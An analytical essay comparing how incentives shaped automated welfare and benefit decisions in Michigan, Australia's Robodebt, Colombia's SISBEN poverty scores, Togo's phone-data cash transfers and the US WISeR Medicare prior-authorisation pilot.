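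The incentive does more to explain why nobody stopped the program. Kohl writes that the state knew what the program was doing. The vendor said it was working as the state intended, and that officials suggested turning it off only when it became a big enough issue in the newspapers. The vendor had reason to blame its customer, but the timing it described fits an agency with no financial reason to look for mistakes.

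### Averaging in Australia

Australia's Online Compliance Intervention was widely known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income recipients had reported with the annual totals their employers had given the tax office. Because the law based entitlement on income in each fortnight, the department divided the annual total by 26.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and spend the other half out of work, claiming benefits and truthfully reporting no income.

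| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging implies | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If, for simplicity, the benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have been overpaid A$400 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,200. Averaging also understates her pay while she was working, but she claimed no benefits then, so nothing offsets the debt.

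The department then asked people to prove that they had reported their income correctly, for years as far back as 2010–11. It billed those who could not, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt used it by default for anyone who could not produce that evidence.

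In 2014 the department's own analysts found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. A royal commission is a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. Like Michigan's 93%, this figure needs careful reading, because a person whose debt was miscalculated may still have owed something. But it left little doubt that the method was inaccurate.

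### Legal advice that went missing

In a June 2014 minute, the compliance branch of Human Services proposed the scheme and stated that legislation was no barrier. The officials behind it relied on a section of the law that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. They were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the planned use was unlawful.

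A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits. In November 2014 it obtained internal legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. Social Services objected strongly in January 2015, when it received a draft brief for the minister. Human Services then sent back a new draft without the words "smoothing" and "averaging" or any mention of new legislation. The Royal Commission concluded that Human Services had dealt with the objection by removing the reference to averaging.

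On 25 March 2015 the Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved a version of the scheme that promised no change to how income was assessed. The anti-corruption investigators later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. The Royal Commission also thought he had set out to mislead Cabinet. The investigators were not satisfied that he had, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

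By the end of 2016 journalists and recipients were criticising the scheme's accuracy, and in January 2017 the department paused it. A second deception came during an inquiry by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the first response to the Ombudsman. She then claimed that Human Services had revised the proposal since that advice, and the investigators found she knew this was misleading. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department restarted it. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how Social Services' lawyers sought advice later that year to justify averaging.

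Arrow's concept of hidden information is the closest fit here. Human Services knew how the scheme worked, Social Services knew why it was probably unlawful, and neither the Cabinet committee nor the Ombudsman received both pieces of information. Computer code played little part in the concealment. The averaging rule can be explained to a minister in one sentence, and officials concealed it by removing that sentence.

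### What officials and ministers stood to gain

The government promised that the scheme would save A$4.7 billion. It saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, InQueensland (2023) reported. In 2014 the compliance branch was already under pressure to pursue more cases, and government generally regarded welfare as a dependable source of savings. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December, made clear to the public and both departments that he wanted to find savings in his portfolio. The Royal Commission judged that the proposal responded precisely to his agenda. In the preface to its report, it remarked on the lengths to which public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

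The reward in Australia differs from Michigan's penalty fund. An official who proposes a saving gets the credit when Cabinet accepts the forecast, but it can take years to find out whether the money arrived, and by then the official may have a different job. Officials get as much credit on budget day for a forecast that counts thousands of debts nobody owes as for an accurate one, so they have little reason to test their forecasts. Fear may have driven officials as much as ambition did. The anti-corruption investigators blamed a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from a deputy secretary, who pushed staff to deliver on time despite clear concerns.

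Departments also avoided bad news. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the culture at Human Services "discouraged the conveying of adverse information" to senior officials and ministers. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took receipt of its critical report. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews of benefit decisions, admitted she had never read a tribunal finding that the debts were unenforceable.

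It is harder to tell whether the ministers acted out of self-interest. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission accused Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism and said that Christian Porter should at least have asked for any legal advice his department held. The Commission also raised the possibility that Morrison suspected the need for new legislation and kept quiet, but the anti-corruption investigators cleared him. They reasoned in part that self-interest would probably have led him to speak up about any deception he suspected, because a minister of his experience would have expected it to come out and damage his government. The Robodebt proposal was also one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. Members of the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and mostly read the finance department's summaries.

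That argument may understate how long exposure can take. In this case it took more than four years, and Morrison had moved to other offices well before then. Still, several officials testified that he never told them to avoid legislation, and a minister who wants savings doesn't need to ask for unlawful ones if staff will supply them unprompted.

### Appeals, courts and the press

MiDAS made fraud findings on its own for 22 months, until August 2015. Newspaper coverage had become embarrassing by then, and lawyers filed a federal class action that year. Auditors mattered more after the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone. The state auditor's report on the agency's notices and the review that Levin pressed for both came in 2016 and helped to show how many findings were wrong. A 2017 settlement committed the agency to human review of fraud findings and to reversing the remaining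 errors.

Robodebt lasted much longer. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the pilot to April 2015 and the end of debts based solely on averaging to November 2019. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same year. Many people had already reached the same conclusion, including members of the tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions.

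Appeals did little to restrain the agencies in either place, even though claimants know things about their own cases that an agency does not. In Michigan, too few people received the notice in time. In Australia, some people appealed and won, but this made no difference to anyone else, because a ruling by the tribunal's first tier decided only the case before it and the tribunal did not publish such rulings. The cases would have become public if the government had appealed to the second tier. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal and carried on, and that Social Services escaped the bad publicity the rulings would have brought.

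Whatever the officials' motives, this strategy made sense for anyone who wanted to keep the scheme going, because cancelling a few debts cost little, while appealing risked a ruling that covered every debt under the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Bernard Murphy, the federal judge who heard the class action, as writing that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing.

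Individuals had little reason to take their cases further. Robodebt wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, which is too little to pay a lawyer for long. A class action lets people with small claims share one lawyer, and the government cannot end it by cancelling a single debt. But class actions are slow, and the first Australian one over Robodebt settled five years after the pilot began.

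### Compensation and consequences

In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, averaging roughly $6,700 each. Most of the 40,000 people accused of fraud had no share in it and had to rely on the agency's own refunds. Kohl reports that the agency still treats a wrongful finding as final if the person missed the 30-day deadline, and that in 2024 it was still taking wages from some of these people. In 2020 the University of Michigan's legal clinic thought close to 20,000 people might be in that position.

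Australia cancelled or repaid all the debts that depended on averaging, under a settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020. A further A$475 million will go to about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, and AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the payment deadline. In each country the public paid the compensation, rather than the officials who ran the schemes. Such a settlement deters an agency only if it harms somebody's budget or career.

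Officials' careers suffered only slightly. Carr records that Governor Gretchen Whitmer began replacing the Michigan agency's leaders in 2021, but the people who left had not been running it in 2013. One earlier director, Steve Gray, had led the legal clinic that fought MiDAS. In the court documents available by 2020, nobody who had built or approved the system admitted responsibility.

In 2024 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to pursue the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (SBS, *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*). It reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it published findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired, and cleared Morrison and three senior officials. It did not refer Withnell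 or Wilson for prosecution because their admissions to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct. According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the investigations that followed the Royal Commission were complete by the spring of 2026.

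Some new checks address the points where the old ones failed. Australian departments must now attach to a budget proposal any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. The Royal Commission also wanted the government to publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider a body to audit them. Progress on automation itself has been slower. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill from September 2026 that proposed mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review. In the United States, federal guidance issued in 2023 bars states from letting software decide unemployment claims without human review.

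### Whether keeping the money mattered

Robodebt shows that an agency can over-claim on an enormous scale even when it doesn't keep the proceeds. Michigan's figures suggest, though less firmly, that taking people out of the process mattered at least as much as the reward. The 400% penalty applied whether or not an employee had looked at the case, yet findings made by the computer alone failed about twice as often.

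Haste and incompetence explain much of how both schemes began. The anti-corruption investigators blamed Robodebt partly on the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law" and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. Michigan had a large debt and a 30-year-old computer system, and auditors were complaining that it let fraud go. Budget-seeking explains little more in either case. Human Services received money to run Robodebt, but nobody has produced evidence that its managers wanted the scheme for that reason.

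Ignorance is a much poorer explanation for why the schemes continued after officials learned of the problems. Michigan kept collecting on findings it had no evidence for. Australian officials removed a word from a Cabinet document, withheld legal advice from an investigator and left tribunal rulings unanswered, all of which favoured the scheme.

When Murphy approved the Australian settlement in 2021, he cited the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The anti-corruption investigators repeated the saying in 2026, but unlike Murphy they had questioned witnesses under compulsion, and they had found two deliberate deceptions. *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* (Lewis and Jones) quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, calling the affair a story of "venality, incompetence and cowardice". Cowardice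 seems to describe most of the later conduct best, and it is a form of self-interest that needs no penalty fund to encourage it.

Michigan's agency probably made larger errors and corrected them more slowly because it kept the penalties it collected and had to give up money to fix mistakes. Comparing Michigan with Australia cannot establish how much this mattered, because the two differed in too many other ways. Comparing reversal rates across US states would be a much better test, since most now use similar software to flag unemployment claims but have different penalties and different rules about where the money goes.

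## Scoring the poor in Colombia and Togo

Colombia allows a comparison that Michigan and Australia could not, because hundreds of its local governments used the same formula, and some of their mayors faced much closer elections than others. From 1994 to 2003 the governments scored households for SISBEN, a national Census of the Poor, and the score decided who could have subsidised health insurance.

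Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a program turned the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education, income and family size into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family scoring 47 or less qualified for the insurance and, after 2002, for other help such as education subsidies and food for the elderly. Economists call this kind of hand-written formula a proxy means test. It estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can see or check, which is useful where few poor people have payslips.

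The national government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software. Municipalities scheduled and conducted the interviews and processed the answers, so a mayor's staff controlled all the data entered into the formula, although they could not change the formula itself.

### Interviews before elections, then scores below the line

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that local politicians used the census in two ways, one after the other. Their 2010 working paper gives the details, using records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

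At first, many people believed that an interview alone made them eligible. Interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of those years, especially in 1997. The timing was strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the interviews had to happen at some point, and a mayor who wanted votes may have put some poor families on the register sooner.

Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. People were also learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview. From 1998, interviewing no longer surged before elections, and an unusual number of families had scores at or just below 47.

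### What a break in the scores reveals

Families with scores of 46 and 48 live in much the same way, so the number of families should change gradually from one score to the next, even across the eligibility threshold of 47. Suppose a city has 1,000 families at each score from 45 to 50, and officials move 300 families from each of the scores 48, 49 and 50 to 45, 46 and 47, spreading them evenly. Each score from 45 to 47 then has 1,300 families and each score from 48 to 50 has 700, so a graph of the scores drops sharply where eligibility ends. The drop of 600 is twice the 300 families moved from each score, because each move subtracts a family above the threshold and adds one below it.

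Between 1994 and 1997, the estimated drop at 47 never exceeded 0.08 (apparently in percentage points of the people interviewed), too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001.

Camacho and Conover then tested explanations other than cheating. To check whether the formula itself produced more scores of 47 than of 48, they simulated all 16 billion or so possible combinations of answers, and found no jump there. Colombia's 1999 recession is also an unlikely explanation, because a recession should push the whole distribution towards lower scores and leave it smooth. They found no jump either when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. The mix of neighbourhoods visited stayed roughly constant, so municipalities had not become much better at finding poor areas.

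Further evidence came from families who matched another family in the same municipality and month on all four parts of the score. Where this was most common, it involved about 415,000 people, 97% of whom were below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk handled all of their records.

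Officials had mostly left the scoring software alone. Recalculating the scores from the recorded answers usually gave the recorded result, so in those cases the false information was in the answers. The exceptions were crude, as when four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. An auditor who tested only the software would have found that it worked and missed the false answers.

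### Votes as the motive

Camacho and Conover built a model of a mayor who can win votes either by holding more interviews before an election or by lowering people's scores. In the model, the share of people above the threshold whose scores the mayor lowers is

p = ψφRb(1 − F) / c

R is the value of winning to the mayor, b is the value of eligibility to a voter, and F is the share of people who already qualify. ψ and φ are larger when a small favour is more likely to change the result, and c determines how quickly the cost of cheating, including the risk of exposure, rises. Halving c doubles the cheating. The pamphlet lowered c because officials no longer had to guess which answers would produce a qualifying score.

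The model predicts more cheating where elections are close. Comparing each municipality with itself over time, Camacho and Conover found that when the winner's lead at the previous election was 18 percentage points smaller, the break at the threshold was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger, or about 15% of the average break. The effect is modest and rests on only 132 observations. However, it appeared only in interviews from the six months before an election, not in those from the preceding six months or from the same months a year earlier. Incompetence does not explain this timing, because badly trained clerks would make mistakes all year round.

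The break was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, so the benefit would have gone to their parties or their own later campaigns.

This is better evidence of self-interest than anything from Michigan or Australia, because the researchers specified the gain in advance and the cheating then rose and fell with it. But it is evidence about officials as a group, and some households and interviewers probably cheated on their own initiative.

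By the working paper's rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, or some 880,000 households at the census's average size. Those three million people equal a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of them may have been needy people whom the formula had misjudged. But an official using local knowledge to correct the formula would not have recorded the same answers for 45,000 people.

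### Whether to publish the formula

In response, the government introduced a second version of the index in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Cheating continued, and by 2008 other researchers had documented manipulation by individuals under the second version. Such a formula is also hard to keep secret, because if a score simply adds up points, anyone with a few hundred completed questionnaires and their scores can work out most of it.

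Two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are suspicious of such secrecy. They treat the agencies and firms that run automated decisions as agents of the public, and argue that these operators often blame the risk of applicants "gaming" the system when secrecy really protects the operators from scrutiny. In their account, publishing a detail creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

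1. The system measures what it is meant to measure badly enough to leave room for manipulation.
2. The detail concerns something applicants can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves the score without making the applicant any more deserving.

A Colombian family could meet these conditions only with some effort. Some people reportedly hid possessions and even borrowed children, but interviewers could see the walls and floors and ask for identity documents. An official at a keyboard could easily change any answer. Publishing the formula was dangerous mainly because it reached the people entering the data, whose employers wanted votes.

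Cofone and Strandburg address gaming by applicants, so their four conditions do not cover an official who both supplies the data and gains from the result. Their remedy of giving different information to different audiences does fit this case. The planning agency could have withheld the exact points from municipal staff, given them to outside auditors, and published the distribution of scores in each municipality. Anyone can find a break at 47 from the scores alone, and publishing them afterwards does little to help anyone cheat.

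They also propose treating patterns of error as a warning sign. If a system's mistakes run mostly in one direction, the law would presume the public is entitled to further disclosure, and the operator would have to argue against it. Under that rule, a municipality with a cliff in its scores at 47 would have had to explain it.

Disclosure works as a check only if someone examines the information in time. The break persisted until the first version of the index ended in 2003, eight years before Camacho and Conover's article came out. But keeping the formula secret makes it harder to question the national officials who wrote it. Cofone and Strandburg see no commercial reason to protect a formula that a government designed for itself, since the public has already paid for it.

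### Ranking by phone records in Togo

Togo removed local officials from the ranking altogether. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, a cash programme for people who had lost income in the Covid-19 lockdowns. It had no register of household incomes, so it first used the occupations listed in the voter register to find and pay informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. It then extended the programme to the rural poor with the charity GiveDirectly. The rural payments ran from November 2020 to August 2021 (*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, 2021).

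Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) designed the method that they describe and evaluate in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, and the programme covered the 100 poorest. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users about their possessions and circumstances, and matched the answers to records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money from the country's two phone companies. They trained a machine-learning model on the matched data to estimate how poor every subscriber was from their phone use. People with a voter card from one of the 100 cantons could register by phone. The programme had enough money for 29% of those who registered, and it paid the ones the model ranked poorest.

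A local politician who wanted to favour a supporter would have had to alter months of records held by a private company. The supporter would also have found it hard to fake poverty, because the model used at least several hundred features of phone use. A simpler rule that paid whoever spent least on calls and texts might have been easier to exploit and was much less accurate.

### How accurate the ranking was

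The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen poor person below a randomly chosen person who is not poor. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. In the rural programme, the phone model had an AUC of 0.70. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have given 0.64, and paying everyone in the poorest cantons, which are smaller districts, would have given 0.59.

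The table shows the share of the poorest 29% of people that each method would reach if it could pay 29% of the population. The last three methods need a full household register, which Togo did not have.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 22% | 24% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures | 39% | 45% |
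| Phone records with machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Index of household possessions | 30% | 54% |
| Ten-question scorecard | no data | 60% |
| Proxy means test | used as the benchmark | 63% |

The phone model missed 53% of the poorest people in the rural programme, against 61% or 67% for geographic targeting. Across comparisons like this one, Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than geographic targeting, but 9–35% more than methods that need a register. The 4% figure comes from the simulated national programme.

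The rural figures may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers could not measure consumption by phone, so their benchmark for poverty was a proxy means test that explains about 48% of the variation in consumption, and they had trained the model to predict that same test. Much of the model's accuracy also came from data on where people made their calls. The model's accuracy varied between regions, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022). When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic targeting.

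Phone data came closer to survey methods in Afghanistan, where it identified extremely poor households nearly as accurately as surveys of consumption or wealth did (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues 2022, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*). *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, gives the AUCs as 0.68 for phone data, 0.71 for consumption and 0.73 for assets.

None of the alternatives tested in Togo involved local officials choosing the recipients, so the study does not show how much self-dealing the phone method prevented, if any. Colombia gives some idea of what it might prevent elsewhere. The proxy means test in the table is the same kind of formula as Colombia's, and its 63% depends on honest answers. If officials padded the list as heavily as in Colombia, they would add one person for every three who qualified. A programme that could then pay only three-quarters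 of the list, chosen at random, would reach about 47% of the poorest people, or slightly more if some of those added were really poor. The phone records did roughly as well, so the case for automation depends heavily on how much cheating there would otherwise be.

### Phone records against neighbours

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tests local choice more directly in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly wanted to pay the poorest 21% of households. It compares a model based on phone data with a proxy means test and with meetings of 12 to 25 residents who ranked their neighbours. The proxy means test identified 52% of the poorest households, the phone model 32% and the meetings 26%. Random choice would have identified 21%.

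Self-dealing does not seem to explain the meetings' low score, because the researchers found no sign that residents left out ethnic minorities or isolated households. Residents were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers. The organisers had asked them to rank socioeconomic status, while the researchers judged the results by consumption, so some of the apparent errors may come from residents defining need differently. But the stakes were small, at about $35 per household in local purchasing power, and people might behave worse with more money.

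GiveDirectly, which has an interest in the method's success, describes the same pilot more favourably. Its summary says that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods". The gap of 52% to 32% contradicts that claim, and GiveDirectly acknowledges further down the same page that the proxy means test was more accurate.

Phone targeting costs much less than a proxy means test. In slides on the project, Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues put its cost at $46,600 however many people it screens. A proxy means test costs $52,900 plus a charge per household, typically $4 but only $1.25 in Bangladesh. For 100,000 households at $1.25, the total is $177,900. The extra cost over phone targeting is under 3% of a $5 million budget and buys a much better list. For 207,000 households at $4, their assumption for Togo, the test would cost about $880,000, or 18% of the same budget, and phone records do more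 good overall. Using actual aid budgets, they preferred the proxy means test in 66 countries and phone records in 10. In another 19, the choice depended on the cost of the test.

### People the phone model never ranked

Many poor people in Togo missed out because they had no phone, so the model never ranked them. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 65% of adults had a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested this only on data from households with phones. The ranking could therefore be fair to the women it covered even though the programme excluded many others.

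Registration was another obstacle. About 40% of the people eligible to register tried to, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, about one in seven of the poorest adults in the 100 cantons would have received money. They aren't independent in practice, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that registration lost more people than the algorithm did. In Colombia, by contrast, interviewers went to people's homes, and mayors seeking votes had a reason to send them.

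In Bangladesh, only 4% of surveyed households had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the rest. Even there, GiveDirectly reports that phone ownership is lowest among women, disabled people and the very poorest. The charity had avoided visits to test a fully remote system, and found that people came to trust it through early payments and word of mouth. It now recommends combining phone data with in-person outreach.

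### Chiefs who know their villages

Removing local discretion also removes what local people know. In *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting*, Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2019) studied two large programmes in Malawi, one for food and one for farm supplies such as fertiliser, in which traditional village chiefs chose the needy households. The researchers followed households closely over time and compared the chiefs' choices with actual need.

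The chiefs did practise nepotism, but it did little damage to the targeting. They also tended to give farm supplies to the households that would get the most out of them, so the villages produced more than they would have if a proxy means test had chosen the recipients. This could have helped poorer neighbours too, because Malawian villagers commonly share what they have. In the 2020 published version, Basurto and colleagues add that chiefs did this mainly in villages with more sharing than usual.

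Malawi's chiefs departed from strict need, as the Colombian mayors did, but with much better results. One possible reason is that a chief goes on living among the people who were left out, whereas a mayor gained votes on election day at the expense of the national budget. A chief also knows things about the households he chooses among that phone records don't contain, and he can't enter thousands of invented answers at a time. If this is right, automation has most to offer where local officials get a clear reward for cheating and know little about the people they are scoring.

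### Who still set the target

Togo's government asked for the phone model to rank people by poverty. It also set the number of cantons at 100, to balance reaching the poorest places against concentrating too heavily on a few regions. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary from a network of development economists, says the program focused on the worst-off people in those cantons because its budget was tight. Aiken and colleagues point out that a model could instead look for people whose consumption had fallen most in a crisis, which would have produced a different list from the same records.

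The earlier phase in Lomé paid roughly 510,000 people, compared with about 140,000 in the rural phase. The informal-worker rule would have been worse than random choice at finding Togo's poorest people. The choice of Lomé is weak evidence of a political motive. A self-interested government might well pay residents of the capital first, because they are best placed to protest, but the lockdowns also began there, and the government's stated aim was to help people the lockdowns had put out of work.

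Automation in Togo moved discretion from local officials to the capital and the research team. This prevented the kind of cheating Colombian mayors practised, but it also made the ranking harder for outsiders to check. Colombia's planning agency gave researchers the answers and scores of millions of people, so they could recalculate each score. Togo's phone records are on restricted university servers, for good privacy reasons. There is no evidence that anyone in the government tampered with the list, but checking would require access to the records, or at least to the scores.

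## AI review of Medicare treatment requests by companies paid from the savings

A US Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has private companies use AI to review treatment requests, and a company earns money each time it refuses a treatment and the refusal stands. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. In Togo, by contrast, software took the choice of recipients away from local officials, and nobody involved earned more by turning people down.

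Medicare Advantage insurers, like the one that covered Walter's nursing home stay, often require prior authorisation, meaning doctors must ask for approval before a treatment. WISeR extends this practice to traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service and had rarely made them ask first.

### Who reviews what

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose non-emergency treatments for review that already had published coverage rules and that it considered vulnerable to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS then picked one company for each state: Genzeon for New Jersey, Zyter for Arizona, Virtix Health for Washington, Innovaccer for Ohio, and Cohere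 Health and Humata Health for the other two.

A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company compares them with Medicare's coverage rules. Software can approve a request on its own, and CMS wants that wherever possible. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, so software cannot refuse a request on its own. The company should normally answer within three days.

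After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also provide the treatment and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim. The doctor or patient can formally appeal only after that denial. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

Private insurers called Medicare Administrative Contractors process traditional Medicare's claims, but in the six states they follow the WISeR company's decisions on the listed treatments. CMS covers the cost of these contractors' reviews whether they approve or deny a request, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. A WISeR company earns nothing for approving a request and pays for all its reviews itself.

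### How a refusal becomes a payment

The request for applications set out the design of the payment, and CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the rule now in force. CMS works out the payment for each refusal in four steps:

1. It takes the average amount Medicare paid for the treatment in that state over the previous 12 months. This includes most other items on the same bill but leaves out the patient's share.
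2. It subtracts a discount equal to the share of claims for that treatment that contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because Medicare would probably have saved that money anyway.
3. It gives the company 25% of the rest.
4. It adjusts the result for quality. A company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points gets the full amount. One that earns 60–84% gets 95% of it, and one below 60% gets 90%.

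For a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000, the reviewing company's payment is a little under $250 at the 3% denial rate that CMS used as an illustration.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average Medicare payment | $1,000 |
| After the 3% discount | $970 |
| The company's 25% share | $242.50 |
| The same share in the middle quality band | $230.38 |
| The same share in the lowest quality band | $218.25 |

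The company receives nothing if it approves the request on a later submission, and CMS takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. It gets one payment per patient, doctor and treatment in any 120 days, however many times it refuses, but a new request after that can earn another.

CMS originally planned to adjust for quality once a year but now does so every quarter. A campaign group's lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, puts the companies' share of the savings at up to 20%, but the guide sets it at 25%.

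CMS counts the whole price of a refused treatment as a saving, even if the patient then has surgery or takes expensive painkillers at Medicare's expense. CMS planned to watch for such substitutes, but its guide does not subtract their cost from the savings. The guide also lets a company refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient documents. If the doctor then gives up, the company can earn as much as it would for stopping a useless operation.

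Since July 2026, doctors can be exempted from review for at least a year if the company approves at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten. The company earns nothing from exempt doctors. Suppose a doctor sends 100 requests a year for the $1,000 treatment. If the company approves 90, the doctor becomes exempt. If it approves 89, it keeps the doctor under review and can expect about $2,670 from 11 refusals the following year, or about $27 for each request it handles. The company is better off exempting the doctor only if each review costs more than that, so cheap software gives it a reason to keep the doctor under review.

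Anyone with the data could look for this with the method Camacho and Conover used in Colombia. If companies were keeping profitable doctors under review, an unusual number of doctors would have approval rates just below 90%. Doctors trying to earn an exemption would instead cluster at or just above 90%.

### What it would take to deter a wrong refusal

If a company refuses a request that meets Medicare's rules and the decision is later reversed, the company loses its payment and earns nothing, the same as if it had approved the request. Under this payment rule, a wrong refusal earns the company money if it stands and, apart from handling costs, loses it nothing if it is reversed.

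Call the payment g and the probability of a reversal r, and suppose CMS also charged a penalty F for each reversal. The company's expected gain from a wrong refusal would be

(1 − r)g − rF

which is negative only if F is greater than g(1 − r)/r.

There are no public figures for reversals in WISeR, so Medicare Advantage has to serve as a guide. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, and 82% of those appeals succeeded. About 9.6% of refusals were therefore reversed, and at that rate the penalty would have to exceed 9.4 times the payment, or about $2,285 for the $1,000 treatment. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* describes a letter citing a government inspector's 2018 finding that 75% of appeals succeeded, which would raise the multiple to 10.4.

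| Chance that someone reverses a wrong refusal | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the payment | Penalty for the $1,000 treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 9.4 | $2,285 |
| 25% | 3 | $728 |
| 50% | 1 | $243 |
| 75% | 0.33 | $81 |

The figure of 9.4 rests on several assumptions. The least realistic is that wrong refusals are no more likely to be reversed than correct ones, because doctors presumably fight hardest over the refusals they think are wrong. If a third of refusals were wrong and only those were ever reversed, a wrong refusal would have a 29% chance of being reversed, and the penalty would need to be only about 2.5 times the payment.

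The calculation also assumes that WISeR refusals are reversed as often as Medicare Advantage refusals. They could be reversed more often, because resubmitting a request with better records is simpler than appealing. Formal appeals may be rarer, though, because a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and risking not being paid for it.

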